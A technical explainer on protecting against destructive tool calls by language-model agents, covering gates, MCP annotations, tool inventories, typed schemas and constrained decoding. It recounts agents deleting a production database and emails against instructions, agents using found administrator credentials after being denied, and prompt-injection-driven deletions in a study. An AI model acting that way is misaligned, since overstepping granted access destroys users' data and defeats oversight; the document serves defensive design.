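# Guarding tool use by language-model agents: typed contracts, previews, dry runs and two-person rules for destructive actions

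## How an agent's tool call takes effect and where it can be stopped

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, receives the request, checks it, runs it and returns the result. Coding assistants work this way, as do personal assistants that sort mail or book travel.

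Most tool calls do little harm when they go wrong. Some are destructive, meaning they remove or overwrite something of value. Some destructive calls are also irreversible, meaning nobody can undo them with the means available and reasonable effort or expense. A gate is any check that can stop a call before it takes effect.

Suppose a company rents storage volumes (virtual disks) from a cloud provider. Some volumes belong to staging, a copy of the system where engineers try out changes, and others belong to production, the live system that customers depend on. The company gives an agent the job of deleting unused volumes. The agent needs permission to delete volumes to do this job, but one wrong identifier can destroy a live database.

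### The path of one call

An engineer asks this agent to clear out old staging volumes. The harness sends the model the request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a call to `delete_volume`, whose only argument is `volume_id`. The call is only text, so nothing has changed yet. The harness parses it and passes it to the tool server, the software that implements the tool. The tool server turns it into a request to the provider's API (application programming interface, the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs) and attaches a credential, usually a secret string called a token. The provider checks the token and deletes the volume. This is the only step that changes the outside world. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model writes its next call.

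The loop can run many times without anyone reading the model's output. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, traced where 40 open-source agent programs send their models' outputs. Of the outputs that steer the program or that the program executes, 73% go only to software or other models.

Many harnesses connect to their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An MCP server gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, and then accepts calls in a fixed format. It can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, though the label's accuracy depends on the server's author. The harness and the server determine whether a given call should run.

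Outsiders can influence an agent through the tool results it reads. The model receives these results in the same stream of text as its user's wishes, and nothing in that stream reliably separates data from instructions. Anyone who can write a web page, email or support ticket that the agent will read can therefore plant instructions in it, which is called indirect prompt injection. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports a test in which small open-weight models worked as agents on the databases of an invented shop. The researchers hid an instruction in one support note and asked the agents for a summary of recent notes. The agents' accounts followed the vendors' advice on least privilege, which means granting only the rights that the work needs. Under this setup, deletions requested by the planted text caused between a third and a little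 over half of the losses of original rows on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. The deletions went through because the accounts had the right to delete rows. The researchers added this analysis after seeing their first results, and larger models may resist such text better, but a database cannot distinguish a planted request from a genuine one when both arrive through a valid account.

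### Five places for a gate

| Where the gate stands | What it can do | Who or what gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Ask the model to avoid or postpone an action | The model, by mistake; anyone whose text the model reads |
| The harness | Refuse a call, or hold it for a person | An agent with another route to the same service, such as a command line; a user who switches the check off |
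| The tool server | Offer a few narrow operations and check their arguments | Any program that calls the service's API directly |
| The service's own API | Demand confirmation, or delay the effect | A caller who finds an older command that lacks the check |
| The credential | Limit which resources and operations a caller can reach | Anyone who finds a broader credential |

Gates further from the model are harder to bypass, but they have less information about the request. The harness has the whole conversation and can compare the call with what the engineer asked for. The cloud provider receives a valid token and a volume identifier, which look the same whether the engineer wanted the deletion or the model misread the task.

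Restricting an agent's account is a weaker barrier than it looks if the agent can find a more powerful credential. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's credential in an application table. Agents on restricted accounts used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them a request. The overall rate was low, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it found it.

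### The PocketOS deletion

A real agent did much the same on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. It deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. He wrote that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the hosting provider, Railway, a single command that deleted a storage volume. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

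By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS still had was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway confirmed the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The API ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to change their minds about the same deletion.

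The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane called every Railway token "effectively root" and said it could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens tied to one workspace or one project and says that this token had the widest scope available, but he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made the widest one the easy choice. He also writes that the old API route set off a cascading deletion that made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

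Railway recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post relaying the news from Railway's chief executive, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. That outcome contradicts *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Techzine and Jacobs, 2026), which describes months of data as permanently lost. However, this kind of recovery has limits. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same help. Someone replied that the cases were very different because the PocketOS snapshot guarded against deletions of whole volumes.

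The nine seconds, the credential mismatch and the rules in the agent's instructions are Crane's claims, and Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Why the agent acted is even less certain. When Crane asked it, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which the press reported as a confession. Futurism warned that an account so dependent on the agent's self-diagnosis is not wholly reliable. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is not a log of what led to the call. The explanation is still useful because it quotes a rule against destructive *git* commands, which act on a code repository. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so that rule, read literally, did not cover it.

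Going through the five places shows how little stood in the way:

- The instructions contained rules against destructive commands and against guessing, on Crane's account, and the agent went ahead.
- Nothing in the harness stopped the call. The agent used a general command-line program to send the request, so the harness had a line of shell code to judge and no tool named "delete volume". Crane does not say whether Cursor's settings required his approval for such commands.
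- No tool server lay on the path, because the agent called Railway's API directly.
- The API asked for no confirmation, imposed no delay and did not check whether the volume belonged to production.
- The token reached everything in the account, and it sat in a file that the agent could read.

The storage design then made the loss worse. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a study of how insurers might reconstruct such losses, identifies two control failures: the agent could reach a broadly scoped token, and production shared one "blast radius" with its backups.

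Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to every deletion through the API and postponed the deletion of backups as well. It also recommends its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent may reach. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue holds only for calls that go through the server. The PocketOS agent would not have needed the server as long as the old token was on the disk.

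Kaya and colleagues compare the PocketOS deletion with two others. In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted an application's production database during a declared freeze on changes, and the platform's rollback restored it. In February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed a database on Amazon's cloud along with its automatic snapshots, and the data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. In all three cases the instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered from a copy the agent could not reach.

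### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her main mailbox. Nobody had asked for or foreseen the deletion in the PocketOS case, but Yue had foreseen that her agent might delete emails. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from the real one. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer on which it was working.

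The account comes from Yue's own posts, which Fortune (2026) also quotes. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) lists it as an incident, with a summary that the OECD marks as AI-generated, so neither report adds much evidence. But the setup is simple enough to learn from. Yue wanted an approval request before each deletion, so that she could say yes or no. She had only instructed the agent to ask, and it could still delete emails without her approval. It had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks, but that did not limit what it could do.

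### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues sort the constraints in an agent program by how strongly the program enforces them. A *prompt-only* constraint is stated to the model but never verified. With a *code-checked* constraint, the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one. A *capability-bound* constraint holds because the model has no means of breaking it, for example because the harness never offers it a certain tool. A model's error or injected text can break a prompt-only constraint, and only a bug in the check can break a code-checked one, while a capability-bound constraint by their definition does not fail.

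Yue's instruction was prompt-only. It would have been code-checked if the harness had held every deletion until she pressed a button, and capability-bound if the mailbox connection had lacked the right to delete. Crane's project rules were prompt-only too. A token that worked only for web domains could not have been used to delete volumes. PocketOS also shows how easily people overrate capability limits. An agent may still be able to do something that isn't in its list of tools, as this one could with a command line and a forgotten token.

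To find out how often real systems rely on each level, Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. These came from 40 systems with 13.4 million lines of code in total, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the constraints from the code, and three of the researchers reviewed the work, some in full and some by sample. They counted 5,017 constraints. Programs checked 70.5% in code and bound 7.6% by capability, which leaves about 22% prompt-only. Among constraints on the request itself, such as the required format of the answer, 67% were prompt-only. Protection was no stronger where the stakes were higher. Where the model's output steered the program or ran as code, 6.7% of constraints were capability-bound, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

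Most constraints are in code, but they often fall short of what the sites need. Other agents, working from a description of each site's job without access to its code, derived 2,699 constraints that the sites ought to satisfy. The programs did not fully meet 63% of them. Although 82% of the sites had code checks both before and after the model's reply, only 5.3% satisfied all the constraints derived for them. Even when a check exists, it may not stop a call. Gemini CLI's optional policy enforcer uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy, but the code allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Where a constraint called for withholding a capability, programs withheld it in 25% of cases, used a code check instead in 40% and relied on a sentence in the prompt in 8%.

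The researchers reconstructed what each site ought to satisfy and found that most of the gaps lead to no harm, so the 63% does not measure how many holes an attacker could use. For 114 of the 1,697 gaps, supplying the missing constraint would break or narrow a path to a harmful effect. These 114 gaps reduced to 60 distinct faults. The team triggered 38 of the faults in tests, and a code patch stopped the original exploit in every one. Fifteen of the patches left some risk, often because the decision required judging meaning, which a pattern in code cannot do.

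The volume-deleting agent runs into the same limit. Its company can write "never touch production" in the prompt, have the tool server look up each volume's environment, or issue a token that the provider accepts only for staging. The token is the strongest of these safeguards, provided that the agent can't get hold of a broader one. But neither the token nor any other limit on the agent's permissions can protect a staging volume that looks abandoned and holds a colleague's only copy of last month's test results, because the agent must still be able to delete staging volumes.

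## Sorting tools by the damage they can do

Most of the volume-deleting agent's calls only list volumes or look up their sizes, so the company doesn't need to require approval for every call. To decide which calls need gates, someone has to list everything the agent can reach and record what damage it could do with each item. Every later gate depends on this inventory, because a harness cannot hold back a deletion if it has no record that the tool deletes. The inventory also has to include access that nobody thinks of as a tool, such as the forgotten token in the PocketOS case.

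### What to record about each tool

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) derives its tool categories from 538 tools on 36 MCP servers. Each tool gets one or more action types, such as read, create, modify, delete, send, spend or execute. Yan separately records how sensitive the tool's data is and whether its effects reach other people, money or the physical world. The separate records matter for a tool that opens bank records, because it only reads data but the data is private.

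The volume agent's owners also need to know how much one call can affect. A tool that takes a single identifier destroys one volume at a time, while a tool that accepts "everything tagged staging" could destroy hundreds before anyone reacts. An agent can repeat a small call many times, so a per-call limit gives little protection without a limit on the total number of volumes destroyed.

Reversibility needs its own entry, and the verb in a tool's name is a poor guide to it. Deletions through Railway's API became much less dangerous when the company added its 48-hour delay. Conversely, a recoverable deletion becomes permanent if someone switches off nightly snapshots (copies of a volume at one moment) or stores them on the volume they protect.

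The entry should therefore describe a tool in a particular setting and name the copy or delay that makes recovery possible, so that whoever changes the backups knows which entries to revisit. Recovery may also be partial, since restoring last night's snapshot loses today's work. A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the mistake within that time.

### MCP's annotations

MCP gives the author of a tool server a standard way to publish some of this information. Since March 2025, a tool's definition can carry four true-or-false labels, which the protocol calls annotations. The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) listed these defaults in March 2026:

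| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a harness can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the approval request |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | True | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

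By default, an unlabelled tool counts as one that may destroy data and reach outsiders. But many servers have no annotations, and according to the blog, harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

An idempotent tool can still do great harm. The documentation of Nuxt, a web framework, labels a tool for deleting user accounts as both destructive and idempotent, because deleting an account twice does no more than deleting it once. A tool without the destructive label can also have irreversible effects. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and an email to a customer is additive, even though nobody can take it back once the customer has read it. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) mentions a proposal for a `reversibleHint`. A fixed label would be unreliable, since a server's author cannot know how each customer keeps backups. The protocol's interest group on annotations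 is considering whether software should determine some annotations at run time instead.

Trust is a bigger problem, because a server's author can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 revision, requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a harness could use a label it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the designers called every annotation a hint and let each harness decide how much weight to give it.

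Wrongly labeling a tool "read-only" can do more harm than wrongly labeling it "destructive". A harness that relies on a false "read-only" label skips the approval request and lets a deletion through, while a false "destructive" label only leads to an unnecessary request. The harness could therefore let labels from an untrusted server add checks but never remove them. The Model Context Protocol's C# reference is stricter and advises against basing any decision about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations.

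Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time. The blog cites software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker, even if each tool looks harmless alone. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the company has to assess each agent's whole set of tools.

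### Labels set by the agent's developer

The agent's developer can also label the tools, so that nobody has to trust labels from an unknown third party. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Its developers label every action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file (always), uses a second model to decide whether to ask before clicking a button (maybe), and scrolls without asking (never).

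Without the middle value, the developers would have to ask the user about every click or about none, because a click can open a menu or place an order and the action itself doesn't show which. The three values don't account for how large the loss could be. Uploading a holiday photo and uploading a customer database are both "always irreversible", so the user gets the same kind of request for each.

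### How well a model sorts tools

Labelling by hand is practical for a few dozen actions, but an agent connected to MCP servers may encounter tools its developers have never seen. Yan tested whether a model could label tools from their names, descriptions and argument schemas. Three people independently labelled 120 of the 538 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of these to refine the instructions for the model, Claude Sonnet 5, then froze the instructions and tested the model on the other 100.

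The model chose exactly the same set of action types as the people for 69.0% of the tools. It agreed with them on the main action, ignoring missing or extra secondary ones, for 90.0%. Searching names and descriptions for words such as "delete" matched the people's full set for 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model, although the model's figure includes the 20 tools used for tuning.

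A missing secondary label can be dangerous. Suppose a tool called `manage_volume` can resize, rename and delete. A model that labels it only "modify" may have the main action right, but a rule against deletion will never apply to it. An extra "delete" label on a harmless tool only causes an unnecessary approval request or refusal.

To measure both errors, Yan simulated a rule forbidding each type of action in turn. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending tools with low-confidence labels to a person reduced the misses to 11% and raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This review helped little because the model assigned high confidence to most of the tools it mislabeled. Only three of the 120 fell below the confidence threshold.

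The labels also varied between runs. Yan had the model classify ten difficult and ten clear tools ten times each. It gave five of the difficult tools different action types on different runs, but labelled each clear tool the same way every time. A harness should therefore store a label once a person has checked it. It also has to detect when the tool changes, since MCP allows a server to change its list of tools. A planned MCPProxy feature would flag a read-only tool that becomes destructive.

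These percentages measure how often the model agreed with people who read the same descriptions, and neither the people nor the model ran the tools. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It can still produce a first draft of the inventory. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the tools the model called harmless, because the dangerous mistakes are among them.

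### Reading the code instead of the description

A tool's description can be wrong through neglect as well as malice. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) gives the example of a tool described only as writing text to a file, whose code also sends usage statistics over the network. This could be a serious leak for a company with secret source code. The researchers therefore work out a tool's effects from its code.

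Their analyser examines every path the code could take, without running it. It looks for calls that write files or open network connections and produces a short list of effects, called a synopsis. For the file tool, the synopsis shows that the text can influence both the disk and the network. The harness compares the synopsis with the user's policy before allowing a call. The analyser uses no language model, so instructions planted in a description don't affect it.

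This method is too strict on its own. The file's location is unknown until the call, so the analyser has to treat the tool as able to write anywhere. A policy that permits writing in only one folder would then rule out the tool. Adam and colleagues ask tool developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual location against the policy for that call. The analyser verifies that the developer has wrapped every effect and that no code tampers with the policy. A remote server would also have to prove that it runs the analysed code.

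The researchers tried a prototype on three programming scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version. The combined method gave the correct result in all six cases. Analysis without the sandboxes blocked the three unacceptable versions but also one acceptable version. One fixed sandbox around the whole server blocked only one unacceptable version, along with its acceptable counterpart. Six hand-picked cases show only that the method can work. The prototype covers only tools written in Rust, and its analysis cannot follow effects into shell commands, databases or web services.

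That last limit matters most for the volume agent. On the company's own machine, `list_volumes` and `delete_volume` both do little more than send a request to the cloud provider. A synopsis would show a network connection for each tool but would miss the deletion, which happens on the provider's side. The description is therefore better evidence than the code in this case, although the code is better for finding undisclosed extras such as the usage statistics. A company vetting a new server can check both and investigate any mismatch.

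### Shells and interpreters

A shell runs any command it receives, and an interpreter runs any program. Even when such a tool's description is accurate and its code matches the description, neither shows what the next call will do. Yan's classifier labels a tool from its definition, without looking at the arguments of individual calls, so it gives the same label to a command that lists files and one that erases a disk.

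The damage a shell can do depends on the files it can change, the credentials it can read and the network addresses it can reach. Its inventory entry should list these and take the label of the worst action they permit. For example, a shell that can read a cloud token with permission to delete volumes can be used to delete them, even if the company has restricted `delete_volume`.

Developers can justify a milder label for a tool by restricting the environment it runs in. Magentic-UI runs model-written code without asking the user, but in a container isolated from the rest of the computer. The agents share a workspace on the user's machine, so files there are still exposed. Adam and colleagues keep a shell command's file changes temporary, check them against the policy when the command ends, and limit network access to listed domains. This protects local files well, but it would not stop a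 shell that has a cloud token and may contact the provider from deleting a cloud volume, because the deletion changes nothing on the local disk.

### The inventory for the volume agent

The company can now assign each entry a decision: allow the call, ask a person, or deny it. Yan's software applies the strictest rule when several match, and asks when a label is missing or the classifier fails. A sensible inventory for this agent might be:

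| Tool and setting | Action | Can the company undo it? | What it affects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_volumes` | Read | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Allow |
| `create_snapshot` | Create, spend | Yes, apart from the charge | The storage bill | Allow |
| `delete_volume` in staging, recent snapshot stored elsewhere | Delete | Yes, except for later changes | Engineers' test data | Ask |
| `delete_volume` in staging, no snapshot | Delete | No | Engineers' test data | Deny |
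| `delete_volume` in production | Delete | In part, at best | Customers | Deny |
| `delete_snapshot` | Delete | No | Every later recovery | Deny |
| Shell in a disposable container, no credentials or network | Execute | Yes, by discarding the container | Files in the container | Allow |
| Shell that can reach a cloud token | Execute | No | Everything the token can reach | Deny |

Deleting a staging volume that has a snapshot still requires a person's approval, because a colleague may not notice the data is missing until the snapshot has expired. The harness cannot determine which of the three `delete_volume` rows applies from the call alone, because `volume_id` doesn't show the volume's environment or whether a snapshot exists.

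## Designing typed tool interfaces

The only argument of `delete_volume` is a string, so the tool accepts any text, including a production identifier, a misspelled one, or the word "all". A type is a rule about which values an argument may take. With stricter types, the company can block many wrong calls before they reach the cloud provider. It can also include the volume's environment in the call, where the harness can act on it.

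### What a schema rules out

Tool definitions usually describe their arguments in JSON Schema, a language for stating which JSON documents are acceptable. JSON is a common text format for structured data.

| Schema feature | What it excludes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Type (`string`, `integer`) | A list or a number where text belongs | Any text at all |
| Required arguments | A deletion call with no identifier | A wrong identifier |
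| Closed schema (`additionalProperties: false`) | Arguments the tool never declared | Bad values in declared arguments |
| Enumeration (`enum`) | Every value not on the list | The wrong value from the list |
| Range (`minimum`, `maximum`) | A retention period of 0 days | A wrong number within the range |

JSON Schema permits undeclared arguments unless the developer closes the schema. A model may add `force: true` because another provider's tool has that option. If the schema is open and the tool server forwards whatever it receives, the extra argument reaches the API.

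The harness can compare a finished call with the schema and return an error if they don't match. Alternatively, the model's provider can enforce the schema while the model is still writing, through constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) defines this as restricting the allowable tokens at each step so that the output fits a grammar or schema. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. The decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they sum to one:

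p′(t) = p(t) / Z, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

If Z is small, the model gave most of its probability to output that the mask forbids. Suppose it has begun a call to delete a volume that is missing from an enumeration of current volumes. It gives 94% of the probability to the missing name, 4% to one listed volume and 2% to another (treating each name as one token). After masking, the two listed volumes have 67% and 33%. The agent then deletes somebody else's volume, whereas the unmasked call would have failed harmlessly because the volume it named doesn't exist.

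In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) asked three Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to pick one of ten tools or answer "None" when none fitted. On the smallest model in English, restricting one-line answers to these eleven options raised correct tool choices by 26.5 points but cut correct "None" answers by 23.5 points. Lee also compared the restricted models with the same models left free to explain their answers, in English and Korean. The restricted models were clearly worse at declining in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and weren't clearly better in any. "None" was always an allowed answer, so giving models a way to decline doesn't fully prevent them from choosing a tool when none fits. Larger models may lose less of their ability to decline.

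### What strict modes promise

Anthropic promises in *Strict tool use* that the arguments of a tool marked `strict: true` will follow its schema and that the tool's name will always be valid. A booking tool that needs the number 2 won't receive the word "two". OpenAI likewise promises in *Structured Outputs* that there will be no missing keys or invalid enumeration values. For tool calls, OpenAI limits this promise to a supported subset of JSON Schema and rejects other schemas with an error. AWS offers the same `strict` setting on Bedrock, its model-hosting service.

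According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the decoder doesn't enforce numerical ranges or string lengths, and these exceptions matter for destructive tools. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries move such a limit into the argument's description, and only some of them check the reply against it afterwards. A developer who writes `maximum: 5` may therefore only be asking the model not to exceed five. For a short range, the developer can list the permitted numbers in an enumeration, which the decoder does enforce.

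Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enumeration values, so it is unsafe to list two volumes whose names differ only in capitals. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that a reply may break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. OpenAI's *Function calling* also describes custom tools that take free text. The tool server should therefore validate every call itself, especially since other programs may call it without strict mode.

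Few agent programs go this far. Weng and colleagues grouped 3,748 code-level constraints by mechanism. Only 59 requested structured output, and 114 checked a value against a list or range. Another 268 constraints on form appeared only in prompts, although code could have checked them. One trading agent's prompt specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

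### Designing out bad calls

A tool such as `manage_volume`, which can resize, rename or delete depending on one argument, is easier to guard if it is split into three tools. Each then has its own entry in the inventory, and the harness can leave the deletion tool out of any task that doesn't need it. Weng and colleagues found deletion combined with other functions in OpenManus, a general-purpose agent whose planner could also delete plans.

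The harness must refuse any tool name it did not offer. In tests of JARVIS, another agent program, the model received an empty list of candidate tools and made up identifiers that matched entries in the full catalogue. The program accepted the choice in all five runs.

The company can also give staging and production volumes different types of identifier. Many programming languages can reject a customer number where an order number belongs. JSON can't define separate types for different kinds of identifier, so the difference has to appear in the identifier's text, for instance as the prefixes `stg-` and `prd-`. The cloud provider's identifiers don't carry this information, but the tool server can issue its own and keep a table that maps them to the provider's. If the deletion tool's table contains only staging volumes, nothing the model writes can refer to a production volume. The table can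 still be wrong, because a production volume that someone has tagged as staging gets a staging identifier.

Tools that run other programs should take a list of arguments instead of a shell command. A shell splits its input at spaces, so an unquoted command to delete the folder "old backups" deletes "old" and "backups". Punctuation in a name can also start a second command. If the tool starts the program directly and passes each argument separately, the program receives "old backups" as one name. The program may still read a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, so the tool must also mark where the options end.

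A tool should convert every spelling of the same path or network address to one standard form before checking it, which is called normalising. The path `/data/staging/../production` begins with the permitted folder, but the two dots lead out of it. The tool should resolve the dots and any links, check the result, and use that same result for the operation. A web address can also point to a machine inside the company's network. Weng and colleagues used an unprivileged account on Khoj, a personal assistant, to fetch a page from the machine Khoj ran on. The option that allowed this had no list of permitted addresses.

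Some arguments don't need to come from the model. The volume agent always works in one account and one region, so the harness can add both after the model has written the call. The model's schema omits these arguments and is closed, so it rejects any call in which the model supplies them.

Code can also fill in some changing values. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up each argument in the current conversation and then in stored results, and calls a tool only when every argument has a value. Small models still choose the tool and help retrieve missing values. The researchers therefore claim to guarantee that every call is complete, but they have only test results for the choice of tool.

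### The volume tool, retyped

The company can replace `delete_volume` with this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_staging_volume",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^stg-[0-9a-f]{8}$"}
    },
    "required": ["volume"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The pattern requires `stg-` followed by eight characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The harness adds the account and region, and the tool server looks up the identifier in its table of staging volumes.

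An enumeration of current volumes would bring back the substitution problem, even though it looks stricter. With the pattern, the model can still write the name of a missing volume, and the server returns an error saying that it doesn't exist. If the model would otherwise write a production identifier, the decoder forces the prefix `stg-`, and the characters that follow will almost certainly not match any existing volume, provided the server assigns those characters at random and never reuses them across environments.

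| Mistaken call | One free string | Typed tool |
|---|---|---|
| The word "all" or a list of volumes | Depends on the provider | Impossible |
| An undeclared argument such as `force` | May reach the provider | Impossible |
| A production volume, correctly tagged | Deletes it | Impossible through this tool |
| A production volume tagged as staging | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| A misspelled identifier | Fails, unless it matches another volume | Fails, unless it matches another staging volume |
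| The wrong staging volume | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| The right volume, while a colleague is using it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| A hundred valid calls in a row | Deletes a hundred volumes | Deletes a hundred volumes |

"Impossible" is accurate only if the tool server validates each call and the agent has no other route to the provider. A schema cannot protect the colleague's volume, because that requires checking the state of the world when the call is made.

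### Valid calls to the wrong object

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes interface misuse, where a call breaks the schema, from semantic misuse, where a call fits the schema but not the task. In the paper's pilot, schemas reduced only interface misuse. The pilot used a single model with half a billion parameters, which completed none of its tasks, so it provides little evidence about capable agents.

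*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a larger comparison, which tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.3% of its replies, but only 79.8% of the individual values were exactly right, and 46.9% of its replies had no errors. The scoring is strict, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American". The benchmark also tests data extraction rather than tool calling, and the researchers' company has a model in the ranking.

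*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the effect of adding constrained decoding to tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and their accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-8B's rate of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but its rate of correct calls rose by only 5.5. The models differed far more in how often they correctly made no call, which ranged from 46.0% to 91.5%.

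Weaker models still break schemas. In the travel tasks of *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), between 3.0% and 7.4% of the Ministral3 models' calls broke the schema, for example by giving a place name where the tool needed coordinates. Constrained decoding prevents these errors but can lead to more outputs that are valid but wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from small models from 61.5% to 100%, while the share with a correct answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share both valid and correct barely changed, because many of the unconstrained models' correct answers were in malformed JSON. This is still a bad trade for a destructive tool, because it replaces malformed calls, which delete nothing, with valid but wrong calls that may delete something.

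Agents often fail to recover from a call that is valid but wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first call to a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier or a date 180 days away. The tool ran the altered call and the agent saw the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, it rose by 44.7 points. The seven models are mostly old and the tools are simulated, and the high starting rate is partly due to a harness that didn't show the models the argument schemas. Language models that judged the final answers against the task descriptions found a rise of only 2.5 points on the same pairs, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's final answer may miss the mistake too.

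### What narrow tools cost

A narrow set of tools covers only the tasks its designers foresaw. If an engineer asks the volume agent to copy a snapshot to another region and no tool does that, the agent has to stop and ask. If this happens often, engineers will be tempted to give the agent a shell, which would let it bypass the typed deletion tool.

Unfamiliar interfaces also cause failures. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on the same actions behind differently shaped tools. When the researchers merged the tools completely, the test system rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls, typically because the model used a tool's original name. Executing each rejected call as the original action it stood for raised that model's success rate by 38 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 69, so the models had often chosen a suitable action but written it in the wrong form. Because this test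 merged tools instead of splitting them, it shows the effect of an unfamiliar interface but doesn't directly measure the effect of narrow tools. A company can reduce these failures by keeping familiar names wherever safety doesn't require new ones.

Splitting tools also gives the model more similar tools to confuse. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) distinguishes three errors: inventing a tool name, choosing a similar tool, such as `send_sms` for `send_email`, and choosing an unrelated one, such as `create_user` for a request to delete an account. Constrained decoding can prevent only the invented names. It can't stop the model from confusing `delete_staging_volume` with `delete_staging_snapshot`, because both are real tools, and that mistake could destroy the copy that makes a deletion recoverable.

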